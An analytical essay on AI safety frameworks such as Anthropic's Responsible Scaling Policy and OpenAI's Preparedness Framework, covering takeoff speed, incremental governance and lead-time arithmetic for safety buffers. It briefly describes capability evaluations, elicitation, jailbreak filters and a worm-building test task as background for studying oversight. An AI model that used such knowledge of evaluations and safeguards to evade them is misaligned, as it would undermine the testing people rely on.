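# Step-by-step AI safety governance and its dependence on slow, continuous capability growth

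## How safety frameworks work and what takeoff means

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which abilities would make its models dangerous and what safeguards it will adopt once a model has them. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and leave everyday harms to other policies. Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers then built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws based partly on such frameworks.

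METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an early statement of the idea in September 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* described the aim as keeping protective measures ahead of AI systems' dangerous capabilities. METR wanted a developer to specify which observations would show that further scaling was unsafe, and which protections it was relying on until then. The developer would also need a procedure for promptly detecting early warning signs, a readiness to pause if protections fell behind, and a way for outsiders to check that it was keeping its commitments.

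Part of the appeal was political. Someone who expects AI to be extremely dangerous and someone who thinks it is too early to worry can support the same policy, because development stops only where tests find danger. This agreement depends on good tests, and METR admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary promises to fall short and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

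### From threat to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out a full cycle in one document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way, but the 2025 text shows well how the mechanism works, and biological weapons are a good example.

The cycle starts with a threat. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure the capability and trace a plausible path from the model to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people must not have been able to cause it with the tools of 2021. In OpenAI's scenario for biology, a model gives a terrorist group the expertise it lacks to make a known pathogen.

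OpenAI derives a *capability threshold* from the threat, describing the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Biology has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, with the right tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement.

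OpenAI can't have a novice work on a real pathogen to test a model, so it uses proxy tests. These cover five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI sets a cutoff score for the automated tests in advance, and a model that exceeds it may have reached the threshold. It uses slower investigations, such as trials in a biology lab or attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous help, to check whether the automated scores reflect what the model can do.

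A low score can also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation per task. OpenAI tests at the highest settings, with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and the best available scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Even then, it treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because someone may later find a better way to use the same model. A model can therefore become more dangerous after its test without further training. METR allowed for this in 2023 by counting better tools and prompting as a form of scaling.

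The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more research. If the model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI must have security controls against theft, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. For example, it might train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor users, or give access only to people it trusts. The committee judges whether the safeguards are enough, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

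The cycle was incomplete for Critical models because OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be sufficient. Its rule in 2025 was to halt further development until it had. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, so it was in effect relying on having enough time to work out the safeguards.

### Applying a rule and rewriting it

Under a safety framework, a company applies rules to make decisions about its models, and it can also rewrite those rules to change what it requires of itself. These two kinds of decision are easy to confuse.

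In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. One threshold concerned models that could help people with a basic science background make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic never established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, and Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for stronger protection. The safeguards included measures to stop the model from helping with weapons and tighter security for its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy.

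Earlier the same month, Anthropic had also changed its rules so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model. Anthropic (2026) describes this on its updates page as a minor revision. It reasoned that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it by tricking the public model than by stealing the weights. That may well be right, but changing a security requirement is a different kind of decision from testing Claude Opus 4 and acting on the result.

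Anthropic made a much larger rewrite in February 2026. According to GovAI, the company had previously committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

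Different people are also responsible for applying the policy and for changing it. Under the 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. It is not always clear what counts as a change. In 2024 Anthropic replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with better ones, then conceded that one could read its policy as requiring a formal update for that.

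The rewriting is expected. In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it" and declined to define the higher safety levels because early definitions "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". *Step-by-step revision* means adopting an imperfect framework and correcting it as evidence comes in. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR with the framing of its 2023 proposal, is one of its defenders.

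### The distance between warning and danger

Developers can correct a framework in response to evidence only if the evidence arrives early. They can arrange for this by setting a *warning threshold*, a capability level below the dangerous one that a model should reach first. The *safety buffer* is the gap in capability between the two levels.

That distance translates into *lead time*, the time between when anyone could first see a warning and when the danger is present. *Response time* is how long it takes to test, interpret the results, decide, revise the rules where necessary, and put safeguards in place. If response time is longer than lead time, even sensible safeguards arrive after the danger. Applying an existing rule is usually quicker than rewriting one, because rewriting requires first agreeing on what the new rule should be.

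Capability has no natural unit, so people in the field often use *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives the example of one computing operation with 2025 algorithms doing as much for training as ten did with 2020 algorithms. In a similar example from Anthropic, developers triple both their training compute and their algorithmic efficiency in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81. Effective compute is a rough measure of capability because it tracks what goes into training. Someone still has to test what the resulting model can do, for example whether it can guide a beginner through growing a virus.

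Anthropic's first policy required a 6× buffer, meaning that tests were supposed to detect danger while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. In 2024 Anthropic dropped the number because it considered the science of testing too immature to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. It also disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Anthropic judged the risk from this to be minimal at the time, partly because capability was improving "more smoothly with scale", but added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

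### Speed and continuity

In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, *takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and it is fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point when it could readily automate 100%.

Capability growth is *continuous* if it has no large jumps between one model and the next, even if it is extremely rapid. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, suggests thinking of continuity as a measure of surprise.

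The processing power of computer chips grew quickly but smoothly. It doubled about every two years for decades, or roughly a thousandfold in twenty years, yet each generation was only a moderate step beyond the one before, so people could predict the next step by extending the trend. Explosives, by contrast, improved slowly for centuries, and then the first atomic bombs released thousands of times more energy for their weight than any chemical explosive. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted that jump.

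CeSIA notes that many people use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably, which confuses speed with continuity. "Slow takeoff" then comes to mean any smooth takeoff, including the version that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has likened to the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. The forum writer Raemon objected to this usage in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. One reader in the discussion had understood slow takeoff as a reason for optimism, "because there’s time to fix things" while AI gradually becomes more powerful.

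Continuous progress doesn't guarantee enough time for step-by-step governance. In Davidson's model, AI capabilities improve continuously with research effort, without any jumps. His best guess is that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them takes 10,000 times more effective compute. If effective compute roughly triples each year, that takes about eight years. But AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks can also do some AI research, which speeds up AI progress. When he includes this *research acceleration* and treats investment more carefully, his best guess falls to five years. When he runs the model many times over a range of assumptions, the median is about three years, and one run in ten takes less than ten months. He expects the further step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take under a year.

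Fast growth and sudden jumps in capability threaten a safety framework in different ways. If growth is fast but smooth, models still pass the warning threshold before the dangerous level, as intended, but a buffer that would have lasted ten months lasts only five if the pace doubles. If growth is slow but jumpy, a developer might go years between major advances and then train a single model that passes both the warning threshold and the dangerous level at once. The slow pace then helps only if the safeguards are ready before that jump.

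By late 2026 this had become a practical problem for at least one developer. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Whether companies can govern AI through step-by-step revision without repeatedly pausing depends on whether that approach works only if capability grows slowly and smoothly.

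## The argument for revising frameworks step by step

People defended step-by-step policymaking long before AI companies existed. The classic statement is *The Science of 'Muddling' Through* (1959), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. He imagined an official setting policy on inflation. By the textbook method, the official would list every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth how much of another. The official would then compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing all public controls. Lindblom thought this could work only for very simple problems. A real official picks a modest goal, such as keeping prices level, compares a few options, tries one and adjusts it when the results come in.

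Revising frameworks step by step also makes agreement easier. According to the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary of Lindblom's article, his test of a good policy is that analysts agree on it, even if they disagree about what it is for. METR had much the same aim in 2023, when it proposed a single policy to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky extended the argument to physical danger. He thought societies become safer largely by making mistakes and learning to cope with them, so forbidding every trial until someone proves it safe also prevents that learning. Suppressing a risk in one place can also push it onto people elsewhere who have no experience of it. Anthropic similarly argues that if one careful developer stops, careless ones set the pace.

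David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, worried about timing. Genus and Stirling quote his best-known idea in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, when a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are obvious, change has become slow and expensive. In his example, designers in 1908 could easily have changed cars but couldn't have foreseen the air pollution. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that mistakes can be discovered quickly and undone at little cost. Only some decisions about AI are like this. A company can change the safeguards on a model running on its own servers, but it can't take back weights that someone has stolen.

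Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identified a problem with this advice. Keeping a decision correctable costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could predict air pollution, nobody could work out how much it was worth spending to monitor it. Collingridge's method therefore needs some of the foresight that he said nobody had. Similarly, an AI company that plans to correct its framework later still has to guess which dangers to test for and how soon to start.

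### When mistakes could be catastrophic

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States had dealt with several technologies that could kill thousands of people, including toxic chemicals and nuclear power. They concluded that ordinary trial and error works well as long as the harm from a mistake is bearable and clear feedback arrives fairly soon.

Early pesticides sometimes met both conditions. Beekeepers noticed their bees dying soon after farmers started using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. To test whether the spray was responsible, entomologists netted a tree with bees inside and sprayed it as usual, and many of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming. Persuasive evidence of harm from DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, so the feedback came much too late.

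When the conditions don't hold, Morone and Woodhouse recommend changing the situation until they do. They want regulators to start with cautious protections, test the danger under controlled conditions, and tighten or loosen the rules as they learn more. They don't think analysis can replace trial and error, because analysis needs information that decision makers lack.

Their best example is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In the 1970s many people feared that this would create new epidemic diseases. Regulators banned the riskiest experiments and required containment for the others in proportion to their risk. Researchers then tested some of the worst cases in the laboratory. The results were reassuring, and regulators gradually relaxed the rules.

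This is probably the most encouraging precedent for safety frameworks. In ordinary trial and error, people learn that they made a mistake when someone gets hurt. A framework is meant to let a company learn from a test instead. When a model crosses a warning threshold, the company improves its safeguards or rules before anyone is harmed and before it builds a more dangerous model.

But Morone and Woodhouse point out that recombinant DNA was the easiest of their cases, because scientists could contain and test the hazard. Regulators also relaxed the recombinant DNA rules after evidence that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Anthropic relaxed its rules in 2026 for other reasons, including that it didn't think it could meet the stricter requirements alone.

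Nuclear power is a less encouraging precedent. Regulators first relied on containment buildings strong enough to withstand the worst accident they considered credible. As reactors grew larger, regulators could no longer guarantee that containment would hold, and they had to concentrate on preventing accidents. The same thing could happen with AI if safeguards that work for one generation of models fail for the next.

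### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

The fullest defense of revising AI safety frameworks step by step is Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published the day Anthropic released its new policy. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on the policy, and led development of the new version. He is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a financial interest in the company's success.

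Karnofsky had always seen the first policy as a "v1", and it frustrated him that people treated it as a "sacred cow". In his view, a rigid commitment makes the wrong choice harder later if its author foresaw the situation correctly, but it makes the right choice harder if the author guessed wrong. Safety staff may then work to meet the rule instead of doing something more important, or follow its wording while ignoring its purpose. Other people may decide the rule is unreasonable and turn against safety work in general.

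Karnofsky draws his evidence from Anthropic's experience. The ASL-3 standard called for strong resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse) about chemical and biological weapons. Besides research, meeting this goal required engineers to build filters into live products and keep them running cheaply, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have managed this without something very much like its policy, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

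Security went less well. Employees disagreed about whether ASL-3 required stopping sophisticated insiders. The company put a lot of work into limiting how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky worries that it neglected duller improvements as a result.

The old policy worked worst at its higher levels. Most people understood it to require protection against state-backed hackers once models became capable enough, and Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would become that capable within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Staff could pursue long shots, or improve security incrementally and hope the deadline was further off than it looked.

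The rule also gave Anthropic a strong incentive to find that a model hadn't crossed the line, because declaring that it had would force the company, under its own policy, to slow down or stop. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure.

Karnofsky concludes that a public goal motivates a company best when it is ambitious but achievable. The 2026 policy therefore includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding but has promised to grade itself on publicly. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that finds more vulnerabilities than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program do. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Karnofsky expects Anthropic to be more honest in these reports than in the old assessments, because a bad finding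 no longer triggers an automatic penalty.

This is a good argument against setting goals that nobody can meet, but it doesn't show that achievable goals are enough. The old goals were based on what would keep risk low. The new ones also depend on what the company thinks it can do, which may be much less than what is needed to keep risk low.

Karnofsky accepts this. He writes that he never believed such policies could make AI risk very low on their own, and he agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies". He defends them only as a way to make AI safer than it would otherwise be, though many people read a much stronger claim into the first policy.

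### OpenAI's case for going gradually

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that many people at the company think the safest route is for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) to arrive soon and then improve slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post, quotes him and reconstructs the argument for this view. Its two authors don't work at OpenAI and aren't fully convinced, but they tried to make the argument as strong as they could.

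The argument for revising frameworks step by step starts from the claim that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one. In a slow takeoff, safety work and regulation have a better chance of keeping up, and researchers can use each generation of models to help make the next one safe.

They then argue that this kind of takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. At the time there were only a handful of leading labs, all Western, so they could more easily agree to slow down. There might also be less *compute overhang*, which is available computing power that developers aren't yet using to train models. A large overhang is dangerous because a developer could suddenly use it all and produce a big jump in capability. A moratorium on large training runs could make this worse by letting the overhang build up.

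The third claim is that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and governments tend to regulate things they can already see. Releasing models gradually could therefore be safer than holding them back. If one company keeps a model to itself, another may release something similar later, and the public will face a bigger jump in capability.

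One reader of the post suggested that a pause might gain six months at today's level of AI but lose three months at a more advanced level. That is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months now. Another reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now. By that estimate, the pause would give up the equivalent of 30 months to gain six. Both estimates are guesses, but the argument could favor moving faster if time during takeoff is valuable enough.

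Finally, the authors claim that people could get through such a takeoff safely. Leading companies could agree to slow down once a test revealed dangerous abilities, and use the time to make their models safe. The authors say they understand this part least, because it mostly depends on how hard that work turns out to be.

A more basic objection, raised by another reader, is that a company can't choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. A company can bring AGI forward by spending more money, but it has much less control over how fast takeoff is after that. If takeoff turns out to be fast anyway, the company has lost valuable time by hurrying and gained nothing.

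### What the defense needs to be true

Step-by-step revision can keep AI safe only if warnings come before danger and response time is shorter than lead time. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, gives similar requirements for managing new technologies in general: people must know enough about a risk to choose a good response and have the legal, political and managerial capacity to carry it out. With AI, they must also do this before an unknown deadline.

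Karnofsky himself acknowledges that early warnings may not cover every risk, because some important ones may not emerge until AI is highly advanced, which would make them hard to study and fix beforehand.

Some of the benefits he claims don't depend on either premise. A public goal can push a company to build better defenses against jailbreaks even if nobody knows exactly when they will become necessary. Publishing risk assessments can also encourage useful discipline at any speed of progress. After Anthropic wrote up its ASL-3 safeguards, employees considering a change would point out that they'd have to explain it in the next update.

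Frameworks can also shape the law even if they give no warning of danger. Karnofsky thinks governments find it much easier to require what companies already do, and several laws now require developers to publish a framework. But one reader of his post pointed out that the laws in California and New York require companies to follow frameworks they write themselves. A company that promises less may therefore have fewer legal obligations.

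Other benefits depend heavily on the premises. Anthropic hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act. That requires an early and convincing warning, and so far the test results have been too ambiguous to settle much. OpenAI's plan to learn from deployment depends on early mistakes being visible and survivable. Using one generation of models to make the next one safe works only if the older models are trustworthy and the jump in capability isn't too large.

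Keeping risk low needs both premises, because a company has to know that it must respond and then finish in time.

### Replies from the critics

Many replies to Karnofsky were about broken promises. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He acknowledged that the text had always allowed revisions, but compared the situation to a website promising never to share your private messages, then changing its privacy policy and sharing them. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Habryka had quoted, answered that he had been describing what the policy said at the time, and that the plan had always depended on frameworks turning into regulation.

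Habryka had warned Anthropic employees years earlier that they couldn't achieve security against state-backed hackers, and that the company would weaken this requirement before it had to meet it. Many dismissed him because he wasn't a security expert. He was right that the company would weaken the requirement, and Karnofsky now makes a similar argument about what is achievable. This counts against the idea that Anthropic simply learned from experience, since at least one outsider had spotted the mistake without it.

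Another reader argued that if the prospect of a pause put pressure on Anthropic to play down risks, as Karnofsky had described, this was a reason to doubt that the company could govern itself. Removing the commitment might make its reports more honest, but it would also leave the company free to release a model that it had honestly described as dangerous. Karnofsky replied that feeling pressure isn't the same as a failure of governance, and that flexible rules aren't necessarily more reckless than strict ones.

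Habryka concluded that people should give up on conditional commitments and push for measures that slow AI down directly, such as making developers liable for harm or stopping data center construction. Karnofsky saw even less political support for those measures. He also thought that testing models and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behave, while attempts to slow AI had achieved little.

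I think the strongest reply came from a reader who compared the old policy to nuclear deterrence.

A promise to pause might have discouraged a race if competitors had believed it, so the fact that pausing looks unattractive in the middle of a race doesn't show that the promise was useless. A threat to retaliate similarly can prevent an attack only if the other side believes you'll carry it out even when doing so no longer helps you. Karnofsky answers that some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Nobody can settle this from Anthropic's experience, because its promise was never credible enough to test.

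Pausing at a warning threshold also gives a company as long as it needs to prepare safeguards before its own next model becomes dangerous, although its competitors can keep going. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but it no longer promises to. A company that keeps building while it works out what to do has to finish its safeguards before it finishes a dangerous model.

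## How early a warning must come

When a company keeps building after a warning, the time it has to respond can be calculated from the size of its safety buffer, the speed of progress and how often it tests its models.

### Calculating the lead time

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of G every year, and the dangerous level is a factor of B above the warning threshold. After t years, effective compute has grown by a factor of G^t. A company whose best model is exactly at the warning threshold will therefore have a dangerous one when G^t equals B. Solving for t gives the lead time:

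*lead time in years = ln B / ln G*

The calculation uses logarithms because growth compounds. Counting doublings gives the same answer. A 6× buffer is about 2.6 doublings. If effective compute grows 12× a year, it doubles about 3.6 times a year, so it uses up the buffer in 2.6/3.6 of a year, or a little under nine months.

The company probably won't notice the warning on the first day, because it only tests its models now and then. Say it runs a test each time effective compute grows by a factor of I. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning threshold on one test, and the company crosses the threshold immediately afterwards. By the next test, effective compute has grown by nearly a factor of I, and only B/I of the buffer is left:

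*worst-case lead time in years = ln(B/I) / ln G*

A company can be sure of responding in time only if this remaining time is longer than its response time. If I is as large as B, there may be no time left, and the company could discover the warning and the danger in the same test.

### Anthropic's 2023 numbers

Anthropic's first policy set a 6× buffer and committed the company to testing after every 4× increase in effective compute. The company made the buffer larger than the interval between tests so that it could safely continue training while it ran them.

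The growth rate comes from a footnote in the 2024 version, where Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train leading models had grown 4.2× a year between about 2018 and May 2024, and that better algorithms were equivalent to another 2.8× a year. Multiplied together, these give about 12× a year.

With these numbers, the full lead time is about 8.7 months and the worst case is about two months. If a model is equally likely to cross the threshold at any point in the growth between two tests, the average lead time is a little over five months. These results are illustrative and assume that growth is perfectly steady, the tests are accurate and the buffer really is 6×.

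They also depend on what counts as growth. The same footnote gives an informal estimate of 3× a year for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, which brings the total to 35×. Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute included better fine-tuning, so 35× may be the fairer figure.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Full lead time | Worst-case lead time |
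|---|---|---|
| 9× (Anthropic's 2026 example) | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 12× (training compute and algorithms) | 8.7 months | 2.0 months |
| 35× (with gains after training) | 6.0 months | 1.4 months |
| 144× (twice the pace of 12×) | 4.3 months | 1.0 month |
| About 1,200× (twice the pace of 35×) | 3.0 months | 0.7 months |

Doubling the pace squares the growth rate and halves both lead times. The last row shows a pace that Anthropic rounded to 1,000× and, in 2024, considered dramatic enough to need its own capability threshold. In the worst case, a company at that pace would have a lead time of about three weeks.

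METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*). The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In the 12× example, a speedup in that range would cut the worst case from two months to between just under three weeks and six and a half weeks. These figures are only a rough guide because METR was measuring what models can do, not effective compute.

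Anthropic's 2023 plan was to pause when the warning came, so the two-month buffer only had to last until the tests were finished. Without a pause, those two months must also cover deciding and building.

### Why slow, smooth growth matters

Scheduling tests by compute automatically makes them more frequent when progress speeds up. If compute grows 12× a year, a 4× increase takes almost seven months. If it grows 12× every six months, the same increase takes a little over three, so the company still tests before its models have advanced too far.

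But the staff who run the tests don't automatically work twice as fast. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision ideally within about a month. That would take half of the worst-case lead time at 12× a year. At double that pace, testing and deciding would take all of the lead time, before anyone had started on the safeguards.

Even perfectly smooth growth can therefore be too fast. Suppose a company with Anthropic's 2023 buffer and test interval needs three months to respond. In the worst case, it will finish responding too late if effective compute grows more than about 5× a year. Every growth rate in the table is higher than that.

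Slowing down helps with this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies should pace their progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In the example, halving the pace would extend the worst case from two months to four.

A slower average pace wouldn't help with a jump larger than the buffer. For example, a company's best model might be 10× below the dangerous level and trigger no warning, because the warning threshold is only 6× below that level. If the company then finds a training method worth a 12× gain, its next model will already be dangerous.

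In 2023, Anthropic promised to test models during training as well as afterwards, so that it could divide one very large training run into 4× steps. This works only if the dangerous ability develops gradually during the run rather than appearing all at once.

The 2023 policy also said what to do if the buffer failed. If a model had already passed the next safety level during training, staff would immediately lock down access to its weights, and senior executives would decide whether it was dangerous enough to delete. The company would then revise the policy, perhaps by testing more often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its argument about the risk from misaligned models.

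### From 4× steps to regular reports

The 2023 policy also required tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If these were as thorough as the other tests, the worst-case warning was longer than two months. A company that tests on fixed dates loses at most the time between tests, so with growth of 12× a year it would have at least 5.7 months of warning (8.7 minus three).

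In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, but kept the 4× rule. It had found that testing every three months made teams focus on running tests often instead of improving them. The schedule was also hard to meet. Anthropic completed one round three days late, and said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it had used the extra time to improve the tests.

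This may have been sensible, since a bad test every three months can easily be less useful than a good one every six. But it used up a lot of lead time. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grows 35× a year, or about 5.9× in six months, which is almost exactly the old 6× buffer. Anthropic had dropped the 6× requirement by then, so nobody could check whether the new schedule fitted inside it.

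Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, thought the new schedule was weaker. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, he objected that the company had promised to check "routinely" whether a full round of tests was due, without saying how often. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already set a six-month limit. But another reader noticed that the old rule had implied a deadline for finishing the tests, whereas the new one covered when to start them. If testing takes a month, this change shortens the lead time by another month.

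Anthropic could also test more often when a model was just below a threshold, because its 2025 policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than a 4× increase. With a 6× buffer and 12× annual growth, testing after every 2× increase instead of every 4× raises the worst-case warning from two months to more than five.

Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than earlier ones. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy has no compute interval or numerical buffer.

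Fixed test dates are easier for staff, but models change more between tests when progress speeds up. If a company with a 6× buffer tested only every six months, and effective compute grew 144× a year, its models could become dangerous nearly two months before the next test. Anthropic tests more often than it publishes Risk Reports, so this example isn't a prediction about the company, but its judgment about when a model needs an extra analysis now matters a great deal.

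The 2026 policy can also give earlier warning through forecasts. One threshold for automated research applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had seen in current ones. A forecast can come before any test would detect a problem, but it is easier to dispute than a test result.

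### Does danger track effective compute?

All these calculations assume that a model's danger depends on its effective compute. This is the weakest part of the argument.

Effective compute is hard to measure. In 2023 Anthropic suggested using cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. By 2025 it planned to combine results from datasets in areas relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It called this an open research question and said it might switch to another measure. It had no good way to measure improvements made after the main training run, so it used the number of months elapsed instead.

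Effective compute is also only a rough guide to any particular danger. If a company trains a model heavily on biology, the model's dangerous biological skills could improve much faster than its effective compute grows. The same 6× buffer might then last a long time for one threat and hardly any time for another.

The formula assumes only that models become dangerous at a predictable distance above the warning threshold, not that danger rises in exact proportion to effective compute. But even a modest error in estimating that distance matters. Suppose Anthropic thinks the distance is 6×, tests at every 4× increase in effective compute, and increases effective compute 12× a year. In the worst case, it would expect two months of warning. If the true distance is 12×, it would get more than five months. If the true distance is 3×, the model could become dangerous about six weeks before the test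 meant to give the warning.

Measuring the true distance directly would mean training a model that had reached the dangerous level, which the buffer is meant to prevent. A company could practice on harmless skills, for example by measuring how much effective compute separates models that can do an easy chemistry task from models that can do a hard one. It would then have to assume that dangerous skills develop in a similar way.

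### Can anyone choose the right buffer?

Anthropic didn't derive its 6× buffer from this kind of evidence. Its 2023 policy listed five placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, such as building a simple computer worm that spreads to unprotected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the warning. Anthropic called this pass mark "conservative" and said it implemented the safety buffer, but gave no reason to think that a model passing half the tasks was 6× below a dangerous one.

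The policy was unclear about whether that score marked the warning or the danger, since elsewhere it used a 50% success rate to define the higher risk level itself. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee said staff used "yellow line" for the score at which they could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, and "red line" for the capability itself. Readers still disagreed about which of these the original policy had described. If the warning and the danger are at the same point, B is 1 and the lead time is zero.

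A buffer also has to allow for mistakes in testing. The same employee said that testers had failed to draw out a significant part of what the models could do, but that this didn't matter much because the models were far enough from the thresholds. That reassurance would not hold for models close to the thresholds. In the worst case of the 2023 example, only 1.5× of the buffer remains when the company runs its test, so the warning comes too late if testers underestimate the model by that much. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) also points out that test results are only a lower bound. Later improvements to the same model use up more of the buffer.

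Stein-Perlman nevertheless defended buffers in an exchange about the 2023 policy. He thought companies that looked specifically for signs of a dangerous ability should be able to notice them before the ability appeared. When a critic asked how likely that was, he answered that a company could make it as likely as it wanted by using more sensitive tests, so he saw this as an engineering problem, not a fundamental flaw.

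A company doesn't need to know exactly how close its models are to being dangerous if it leaves a large enough margin. If it is unsure whether its margin is 3× or 12×, it can use easier tests, which models will pass earlier. But easier tests also produce more false alarms, and they can't give warning of an ability that shows no early signs.

The critic wanted companies to adopt the stronger safeguards before test results required them, because a model may come to need them between one test and the next. Suppose Anthropic's researchers think there is a 10% chance that the next 4× increase will take a model over the warning threshold. Having a buffer doesn't settle whether they should carry on and accept the risk or pay for safeguards that they probably don't need yet.

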